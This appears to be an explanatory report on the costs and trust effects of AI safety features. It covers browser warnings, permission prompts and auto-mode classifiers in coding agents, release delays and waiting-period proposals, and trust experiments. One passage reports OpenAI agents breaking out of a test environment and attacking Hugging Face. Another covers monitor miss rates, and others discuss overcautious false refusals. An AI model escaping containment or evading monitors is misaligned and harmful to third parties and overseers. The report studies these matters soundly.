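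| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warning types, people heeded the warning most of the time. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning. Part of the difference from Firefox arose because Chrome warned on every visit, while Firefox by default remembers a site that the user has accepted. If a person turns back from one faulty site and proceeds to another on nine visits, Chrome records nine click-throughs in ten warnings (90%), while Firefox records one in two (50%).

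Seeing repeated warnings may also have made people pay less attention to them. Unrecognised issuers, the most common certificate error in Chrome, caused 56% of these warnings, and people clicked through 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates caused 17.6%, and people clicked through 57.4% of the time. People also responded faster to the more common warning. Habituation would explain these results, but Akhawe and Felt couldn't see which sites people were visiting, and some people may have known from experience that a site with an unrecognised issuer was safe.

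Time spent on the warning was a useful clue to attention. Of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, hardly enough time to read it. Of those who turned back, 47% decided within 3.5 seconds. Users clicked the link to an explanation in only 1.6% of cases, so designers can't count on that link to inform users. Extra clicks didn't seem to deter people much. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users dismissed theirs more often.

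Adrienne Porter Felt and her colleagues at Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. Felt's slides report that in a field test, people heeded the old warning 30.9% of the time and one redesign 32.1%. A version that made the safe choice prominent and the risky one hard to find reached 58.3%. Each figure comes from more than 4,000 warnings, so chance can't explain the increase to 58.3%. After Google released the new design, the rate among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%, according to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*.

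The redesign succeeded only partly, because people obeyed the warning more often but did not understand the danger much better. Obeying it protects users when an attacker is on the connection, but many certificate errors come from legitimate websites with faulty settings. A user who turns back from one of those sites loses access to a harmless page, much as with a false refusal. A more persuasive warning can therefore increase protection but also raise the alignment tax, unless browser makers also reduce false alarms.

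### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents have revived the problem and made it much more frequent, because one agent can issue hundreds of commands in a day. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in removing interruptions from its product.

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole piece of work. They evidently read plans more closely than single commands, though many probably rejected a plan because they wanted the work done differently, not because it was unsafe.

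Many users had already turned off at least some permission prompts, which a company would miss if it looked only at the prompts people still answered. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. As of June 2026, 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking.

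To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is the most direct evidence so far that people using coding agents become habituated to permission prompts.

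The 13.6% probably understates how careful developers are with their own work, because the testers were in an artificial environment where a mistake had no consequences for them. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by the artificial environment, which was the same throughout.

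Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones without asking the user. It stopped 937 of the 1,053. The testers had caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The classifier did less well on dangerous actions from real work, missing 17% of 52 in results Anthropic reported in March. Because that sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic conceded at the time that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

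In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automatic review. Anthropic says that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review). Productive teams may have adopted auto mode sooner, so removing permission prompts may explain only part of the difference.

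Another way to reduce prompts is sandboxing, which runs the agent in a restricted area where it can change only certain files and reach only certain websites. Since a mistake inside the area can do little damage, the agent needs permission only to go outside it. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Some of the burden moves to setting up the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and some tasks need access that the sandbox blocks.

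### What six prompts a day would cost

Suppose the invented company's approval step asks each of its 100,000 subscribers for six approvals a day, that each takes five seconds, and that people work 20 days a month:

6 × 5 seconds × 100,000 × 20 = 60 million seconds, or about 16,700 hours a month

This is only 10 minutes per subscriber, but if their time is worth $30 an hour, also an invented figure, the total is $500,000 a month, or $6 million a year. That is a quarter of the company's revenue and 80 times the $75,000 a year it expects to spend on developing the feature. If users also need 25 seconds to regain their concentration after each interruption, the time lost rises to 100,000 hours a month.

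By Herley's method, if each disaster destroys a week's work (40 hours), the approval step has to prevent about 417 disasters a month to save as many hours as users spend on it (16,700). To prevent that many, subscribers who catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would have to see about 3,100 such commands among their 12 million monthly prompts, or roughly one in 3,900. If habituation lowers the catch rate to 5%, they would have to see about 8,300. Counting leaked passwords and other harm to outsiders would lower these thresholds.

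A sandbox that removed 84% of the prompts would reduce the time subscribers spend on approvals to about 2,700 hours a month. The company shouldn't count on the full reduction, because its approval step already skips harmless commands, whose prompts are the easiest to eliminate. It could instead ask subscribers to approve one plan a day. At a minute per plan, this would take about 33,300 hours a month, twice as long as the six quick approvals, but subscribers would be more likely to read what they were approving.

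## Estimating how long safety work delays a release

Safety work costs money in wages and computing, and it can also cost revenue by delaying a release. More work doesn't always mean a longer delay. Twelve person-months of work may not move the release date at all, while a test that needs only one engineer can move it by a month.

### Why hours of work and days of delay differ

Safety work delays a release only when the company can't do it alongside other work the release needs. Suppose the coding-assistant company needs eight weeks to rebuild the part of its product that runs commands, then five weeks to update the billing system, help pages and installer. It also plans four weeks of testing to see whether the approval step catches dangerous commands.

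| Schedule | Rebuild | Billing, help pages, installer | Safety testing | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety testing | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–13 | None | End of week 13 | None |
| Testers need only the rebuilt code | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–13 | Weeks 9–12 | End of week 13 | None |
| Testers need the finished product | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–13 | Weeks 14–17 | End of week 17 | Four weeks |

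The testers work the same hours in the last two schedules, so their wages are the same, but only the last schedule has a time-to-deployment tax. To estimate this tax, the company has to compare two schedules:

delay = release date with the safety work − release date without it

When testing runs alongside the billing work, it finishes a week early, so it could overrun by a week without delaying the release. But if the testers find a fault at the end of week 12 and the repair takes three weeks, the release slips to the end of week 15.

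Yudkowsky's 2017 proposition is about serial time, which extra staff can't shorten. Four people might finish 12 person-months of programming in three months, but a test that requires an agent to run for ten days takes ten days no matter how many people work on it.

The delay also depends on which version the testers need. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a minimum testing period for AI models, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. A developer would regularly save copies of a model during training and register each with an auditor. Until the period ended, it could use a copy only for safety testing, but it could keep training the model. If the clock started with the first copy, the period might end before training did, causing no delay. If it started again with the final version, as annawang prefers, the developer would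 have to wait the full 10 days before using that version. The stricter rule takes longer, but tests on an early copy may miss faults in the finished model.

### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment during a test of hacking skill and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the research environment and extended its monitoring.

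The company soon had another reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its next model, Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High". It paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

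On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that much of the work on Astra would stay paused until the company moved it to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release and was still holding back some smaller experiments. Within days it began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra.

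None of this shows how many weeks late GPT-6 Astra was, because OpenAI didn't publish its original planned release date. Adding the pauses together would probably overstate the delay, since some of them overlapped. The large run was also for future versions of Astra, so pausing it may not have delayed GPT-6 Astra at all.

Some of the lost time is also hard to classify as an alignment tax, because OpenAI was partly repairing weaknesses that an accident had exposed. If it had isolated its test environments properly from the start, it would have done that work earlier, perhaps alongside other work, and might have avoided the sudden stop.

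OpenAI avoided some delay by restricting Astra's release. At first it let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and it warned other users that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Releasing a model earlier can therefore cause more false refusals, as it did with Anthropic's cautious filters on Claude Fable 5.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was planned for October but never came out. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had withheld it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026).

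If GPT-6.2 simply replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited between a few days and two months longer than planned. But OpenAI may have intended to release GPT-6.2 in November anyway. In that case GPT-6.2 was on time, and customers only had to use GPT-6 instead of GPT-6.1 for a few weeks. OpenAI also lost whatever work on GPT-6.1 it couldn't reuse.

### Anthropic's delay before training

Anthropic's main delay came earlier in development, before pretraining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy). He said that no incident, or suspicion of one, had caused the delay.

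Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will extend its next model's delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. More than 100 technical staff were moving from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens had moved in recent months. These moves could slow later models too, but Anthropic hasn't estimated by how much.

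The LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced Amodei's paragraph about the delay. One reader asked whether the pause was real and suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. That is some reassurance, but outsiders can't settle the question without seeing Anthropic's schedule from before the decision.

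A six-week delay to pretraining doesn't necessarily make the finished model six weeks late. Researchers can use the time to improve the training data or prepare the safety tests, which may shorten later stages. But the model could be more than six weeks late if the delay causes it to miss a reserved period on a computing cluster.

The effect on AI progress in general could be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated it with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is for a distant milestone, not for Anthropic's next product.

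### Proposed waiting periods and their critics

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants a law that would impose a longer wait on every frontier developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

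These waits restrict the company's internal use of the new model but not its sale, so the rule itself needn't delay the release. It instead hampers work on the next model, which the company has to develop with less capable tools. Amodei wants to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check the results.

Forecasters have estimated how long the waits would delay AI milestones. Lifland estimated the delay to the full automation of AI research and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence.

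| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for a wait of 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months later, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days later |

The company would have to wait again for each new model, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. But it is less than all the waits added together, because researchers can keep using the best model that has already completed its wait. Gould and Bostock point out that this model is only slightly behind the newest one.

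Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not fully independent. Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain. For the longer wait, he assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which is stricter than what Amodei proposed.

Häggström (2026) makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If Anthropic is six generations away from losing control of its AI, waiting 14 days at each generation gains 84 days. Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the waits, which exaggerates the benefit, and he suspects that the number of generations is lower than six. He considers the commitment to wait hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should abandon the project unconditionally.

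The estimated delays look short compared with the slowdown Amodei wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote him as saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Their estimate of 126 days is about a third of a year. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think that safety needs many more years, which would probably require an international agreement.

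Another proposal would make the length of the delay depend on evidence. A company would have to write a safety case, an argument that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found it unconvincing, the company would have to stop development until it had dealt with their concerns. In principle, this matches the delay to the risk better than a fixed wait, which ends on the same day regardless of the test results.

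Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that controlling deployment does not address other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research. The controls might also come too late if progress is hard to stop at short notice. Westover's more basic objection is that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects that, under strong pressure to continue, auditors will approve dangerous models based on weak arguments.

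*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes instead to limit the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. In its example, a company spends 64% of its computing on this research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the rapid, self-reinforcing phase of AI progress by about a year. This estimate is also rough, and they expect a year to be too short unless governments use it to agree on something more lasting.

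Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, and he thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

Most of these critics see delay as the benefit, so they consider a rule that barely delays a company a failure. A product manager usually wants the same safety with as little delay as possible. A fixed wait is easy to schedule, but with a safety case, the company has to allow for the chance that the auditors will reject its argument and development will stop for an unknown period.

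### Practice, harder tests and the 50% claim

Delays can shrink when a company repeats the same safety work. Leike estimates that OpenAI's delay fell from about nine months to three once it had the tools. Part of the original nine months went on inventing a method, which the company didn't have to do again. A company that assumes its second release with a safety feature will take as long as its first may therefore overestimate the delay.

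The time can grow again as models become more capable, because testers must look for new kinds of failure. annawang expects some of these to take longer to find, such as problems that involve swarms of agents, long tasks or a model's memory. If an agent misbehaves only in the second week of a job, a three-day test won't reveal it. By 2026, OpenAI had years of practice training and testing models, but it had never before released one with Critical hacking ability.

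The 2026 delays are only weak evidence about Yudkowsky's claim that careful projects ordinarily take at least 50% longer. A six-week delay would add 50% to a project that otherwise took 12 weeks. If we assume, only for the arithmetic, that a new generation of models normally takes nine months, a six-week delay adds about 15% and a two-week pause about 5%.

Neither these low percentages nor OpenAI's "great cost and delays" is enough to test Yudkowsky's claim. The percentages count only the latest additions to the schedule, while his reckless project would also skip all the safety work that OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing. His claim is also about an entire project to build very advanced AI, whereas most of the delays reported in 2026 affected one stage of one model.

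All the dates and reasons also come from the companies or from news reports based largely on what they said. Both companies benefit from appearing careful, and neither built a second version of its model without the safeguards to see how much sooner it would be ready. A dated plan from before the safety requirements changed would be better evidence, especially if it showed which later steps had to wait for the safety work. A company can easily keep such a record of its own releases.

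### What three weeks cost

Suppose the invented company's release will bring in an extra $200,000 a month. The testers can do one of their four weeks of work on the rebuilt code, but they need the finished product for the other three. The release is therefore three weeks late:

$200,000 × 12 ÷ 52 × 3 ≈ $138,000

This equals the annual revenue from about 577 subscribers. The company pays it only once per delayed release, whereas a filter has a running cost.

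The $138,000 estimate applies if the company never gets the three weeks of revenue back, which is reasonable to assume if the release will become outdated on a fixed date, for instance when a rival brings out something better. If the release would instead sell for 24 months whenever it started, the company would still receive the whole $4.8 million, but three weeks later. At 8% annual interest, the delay would cost about $22,000.

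The loss is larger if the first weeks are the most valuable. Willison (2026) posted an argument in June that developers of frontier models earn back much of the enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competition reduces their margins, so each week of delay uses up part of a short period. If the coding assistant's release would earn $300,000 in its first month and less afterwards, and a delay wouldn't change when rivals catch up, losing the first three weeks would cost about $208,000.

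The company should also subtract the costs it avoids by delaying. If serving the extra customers would take $60,000 a month in computing, the release is worth $140,000 a month, and the three-week delay costs about $97,000.

The development tax already includes the testers' wages, so adding them here would count them twice. Wages for staff who are idle during the delay are a separate cost. At $15,000 per person-month, five idle programmers would cost about $52,000 over the three weeks, but most companies can give them other work.

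Assuming every test will pass makes a schedule too optimistic, as GPT-6.1 Astra's cancelled release shows. If the tests have a one-in-four chance of uncovering a fault that takes another four weeks to fix, the expected delay rises from three weeks to four, and the expected cost from $138,000 to about $185,000.

The company could reduce the delay by releasing part of the product on time. Suppose the three weeks of testing concern only commands that change databases, and those commands account for a fifth of the release's value. Leaving them out at first would cut the cost of the delay to about $28,000. The readable log needn't delay anything, because the company can add it after the release. Postponing the approval step would leave subscribers without its protection until it was added.

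## Testing whether safety and transparency features change users' trust

The coding-assistant company now has estimates of what each feature would cost. Before committing to either one, it can test on a small group of subscribers whether the feature makes them trust the assistant more. A questionnaire can show whether trust rises, but to find out whether the assistant deserves the extra trust, the company also has to watch what subscribers do when the assistant is wrong.

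### How to run the test

The company should randomly assign subscribers to a version with the feature or to the baseline. If subscribers chose for themselves, those who turned on the readable log might already be more careful than the rest, and the comparison would mix the effect of the log with that of their habits.

Both groups then answer a trust questionnaire, usually by rating their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements should be about relying on the assistant when the subscriber can't check its answers, because general ratings tend to measure how much people like a product. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people rate an AI system on 13 items, including how trustworthy, likable and efficient it was. The ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one score.

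People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. *Imagining a Muslim Internet* (Taposhi, Niloy et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which Muslim participants said they trusted religious scholars over AI, but chose the AI's answers when they didn't know the source of each answer. The company therefore needs to measure reliance separately, by tracking how often people accept the assistant's work when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Serious faults are rare in normal use, so the company has to plant some in a test environment where they can do no damage.

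The size of the groups depends on how small a change the company wants to detect. A common rule of thumb is:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings vary. If it is 1 point, a test needs about 400 people in each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points.

Suppose the company tests the readable log by asking each subscriber to review 20 finished tasks, 4 of which contain a planted fault, and decide whether to accept the work. The figures are invented.

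| Measure | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Correct work accepted | 80% | 84% |
| Faulty work accepted | 40% | 70% |
| All work accepted | 72% | 81% |
| Right decisions | 76% | 73% |

Trust and acceptance both rose with the log, but subscribers made slightly worse decisions, perhaps because a long, tidy log made the work look thorough and few people read it. In every 100 tasks, they accepted 14 faulty ones instead of 8. If a fault takes an hour to repair later and needlessly redoing correct work takes 10 minutes, the time lost per 100 tasks rises from 640 minutes to about 970. A company that measured only trust and acceptance would miss this loss and consider the log a success.

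The result also depends on the share of faulty tasks, which is 20% in this test. If only 2% of real tasks were faulty and subscribers accepted correct and faulty work at the same rates as in the test, right decisions would rise from 80% to 83% with the log, and the time lost would hardly change. The company should recalculate the last two rows using its own fault rate. But the acceptance rates may not stay the same, because people who rarely see a fault may stop looking for one.

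### Explanations can repair trust or damage it

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it. The finding supports the belief that explanations usually help build trust, though other things matter too. It doesn't show that users' trust was deserved, because an explanation that made people trust a bad system more would also strengthen the correlation.

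An average can also hide opposite effects on different users. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 learners on an online course who graded one another's essays. A statistical procedure adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner to one of three levels of transparency. Four questions then measured trust by asking whether the learner understood the grading and found it fair, accurate and trustworthy. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 6. A grade counted as lower than expected if it was more than 2 points below the one the learner had given their own essay.

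| What the learner saw | Grade as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade and how the procedure adjusted it | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| All of this, plus the original and adjusted grades from each peer | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed learners had higher trust when they saw an explanation of the procedure and lower trust when they saw the extra detail. Kizilcec suggests that the individual grades may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result. Transparency made no clear difference for learners who got the grade they expected.

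This experiment was too small to prove that there is a right amount of transparency, though it is often cited as proof. About half of each group was disappointed, so each average in the last column comes from only 15 to 20 people. The difference between any two of these averages has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The repair (0.70 points) could therefore be chance, and the later loss (0.95) is only just outside the margin. The explanation also included the claim that the procedure corrected for bias, so it reassured learners as well as informing them. The experiment gives companies a reason to look separately at users whom the system has just disappointed, but not to treat the middle level of transparency as a rule.

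Other research also found that the way something is explained matters. *Trustworthy Transparency by Design* (Zieglmeier and Pretschner, 2021) cites studies in which too much detail, poor framing or technical language made transparency useless or harmful to trust. Zieglmeier and Pretschner also built software that shows people each use of their personal data, which resembles the assistant's log. Focus group members who tried it over three months found it beneficial and felt empowered. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a log helps people catch mistakes.

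### Designs that made people check the AI

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured trust and reliance separately. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which correctly identified the ingredient to replace. The analysis covered 199 people.

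Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence. Others used "cognitive forcing" designs, which encourage people to think before they accept an answer. These participants had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. A third group had no AI. The table shows the results for finding the ingredient to replace, with trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

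| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

The AI helped people overall but made them much worse on the questions it got wrong. Cognitive forcing reduced that harm but didn't improve the total score, probably because people also rejected more of the AI's good suggestions. By a rough calculation from the averages, people in the cognitive forcing group succeeded 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

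Buçinca and colleagues report that people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least, but the evidence for this trade-off is weaker than that summary suggests. The overall differences in trust and liking between the two kinds of design were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence comes from correlations and from the half of the sample who enjoy demanding thought. In that half, cognitive forcing lowered trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and cut the share who followed a wrong suggestion from 77% to 57%. In the other half, trust stayed at 3.93 while success on questions the AI got wrong rose from 9% to 26%, so better checking didn't always lower trust.

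The approval step is a form of cognitive forcing because it makes subscribers stop before a risky command runs. But participants in the study chose ingredients for pictures of meals, which had no consequences, and each saw only 24 scored questions. People become less attentive after many permission prompts, so a short test would probably overstate the approval step's benefit.

### How people judge refusals, vague answers and stated doubt

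A refusal is a safety feature that users notice at once. Nahar and colleagues used the 13-item rating in a study of 599 people in the United States. Each person saw 18 questions with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance, some correct and some deliberately false. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two or four of the questions, either with a reason (too little or conflicting information) or without one.

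People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then refusals. Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when the system refused twice. When it refused four times, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance. But the overall rating of the system, which included trust, didn't differ significantly between the groups, except that people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused about 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. People can dislike a refusal without thinking worse of the product, so a survey that appears right after a refusal may exaggerate the damage.

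The participants preferred an answer that seemed plausible to no answer. Nobody told them which answers were false, and the average accuracy rating for false answers was about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for correct ones. The result therefore doesn't show that people want answers they know to be false.

Nahar and colleagues also expected that a system that sometimes refused to answer might seem more careful, so that people would believe its other answers more, but participants didn't. The researchers take this as a sign that users don't recognise caution as good judgement, but the refusals in this experiment didn't reflect good judgement. They were spread evenly over the questions, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so participants were right not to trust those answers more. A fairer test would use a system that refuses mainly when it would otherwise be wrong.

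When a request might be dangerous, how a system refuses affects users' ratings more than their reason for asking does. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to play users with harmless or malicious motives and rate eight replies each. The replies complied fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, suggested a safer topic or gave only general information. People liked full compliance best, even when playing someone malicious. Among the refusals, they preferred general information, which lowered their ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

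That result needs caution because the general replies were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that anything was missing, yet participants rated them as more transparent than an open refusal. A company that relied on these ratings could end up hiding its refusals, and users might be angry when they found out, as researchers were about the invisible limit in Claude Fable 5. Zheng and colleagues also measured satisfaction and willingness to use the system again, but not trust. General replies that include a notice that details have been left out would be worth testing.

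A system can also give an answer but mark it as uncertain. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. This helps if the model uses such phrases mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If it adds them to every answer, people will either ignore them or reject good answers. In the experiment with meals, showing a confidence percentage when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone, so a number may not be enough to make people check.

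### What users of a protective browser forgave

Short experiments can't show how trust develops over months, but a study by Taposhi and colleagues offers some evidence. They interviewed 16 people in Bangladesh who had used Kahf for between one month and three years. Kahf is a web browser for Muslims that blurs immodest images and blocks gambling sites and other forbidden content.

Many of these users found Kahf slower than Google Chrome but accepted this because the browser matched their values. One had installed and deleted it at least ten times since 2024 while waiting for a good update. Users were much less forgiving when the filter failed. Several complained that Kahf blurred a video's thumbnail but not the video itself, and one said the makers weren't keeping their word. Taposhi and colleagues call the point at which users see a flaw as a betrayal the "usability-faith threshold".

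Users also had different grounds for trusting the browser. One downloaded it mostly because well-known religious scholars had vouched for it, and hadn't tried to find out how it worked. Another relied on the character of a man who represented the product. Others wanted proof. One checked who the developers were and where they came from before installing it, and another wanted the makers to publish the code so anyone could inspect it. A third thought religious branding could itself be dangerous because it makes people less careful.

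Interviews with 16 people can't show how common these attitudes are. Most participants came from Facebook groups about the browser or from a university, and people who couldn't tolerate the slowness had probably stopped using it before the researchers recruited participants. Still, the distinction is plausible for other protective products. Subscribers might forgive an approval step that is slow or ugly, but not one that lets a command delete their database. If so, advertising a safety feature makes its failures more damaging, and the company should measure trust both during normal operation and after a deliberately introduced failure.

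The two kinds of user also need different evidence. An endorsement or a badge can be an easy way to raise trust, whether or not the product deserves it. A published test report or open code helps only people who can judge it or who rely on someone who can.

### Why admitting the use of AI lowers trust

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust in the person who discloses it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona article, reports that the university's Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found a drop in trust in every one. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that a person had reviewed the work, or that AI had only proofread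 it, didn't prevent the drop. Studies of journalism have suggested a similar problem, which *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) calls a "transparency dilemma".

These percentages are changes in ratings, so a 20% drop doesn't mean that a fifth of clients would leave. They also measure trust in people and firms that use AI, not in AI products. Subscribers to a coding assistant already know that AI writes the code, so they would learn nothing from a label. The findings matter more for a company whose customers think they are dealing with a person, for example when AI answers their complaints.

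Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when someone else revealed the use of AI. A firm that stays silent therefore risks losing more trust than it would by disclosing. Suppose trust is 4.0 if nobody finds out, 3.3 if the firm discloses and 2.5 if someone else exposes it (all invented figures). Silence then produces more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below about 47%. This calculation leaves out what the firm owes its customers and any legal duty to disclose.

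*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) examines why trust falls when people disclose that they used AI. In one experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. With so few people, the true difference could be from about 0.04 to 0.82 points, but a further experiment and the 13 earlier ones support the finding that disclosure lowers trust.

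People who knew the director had used ChatGPT thought his way of working was less typical and saw him as less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that people first notice something unusual, then look more closely, and then doubt the person's effort and sincerity. Disclosure changed each judgement, but the experiment can't establish their order because the researchers measured the judgements without changing them one at a time.

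### Is lower trust a failure or better calibration?

If honest disclosure lowers trust, it may have harmed a good product's reputation, or it may have corrected a mistaken belief that led users to trust the product too much.

Lower trust after disclosure may be better calibrated. People who read a letter with no disclosure probably assume that a person wrote it, so their higher trust rests partly on a false belief, and the firm never had a right to it. Learning that AI did the work may also help people judge its quality, because AI tools make mistakes and a professor who hands over the grading might overlook them. It can even be reasonable to trust someone less for making little effort, since a person who takes a short cut with a dismissal letter may take one elsewhere.

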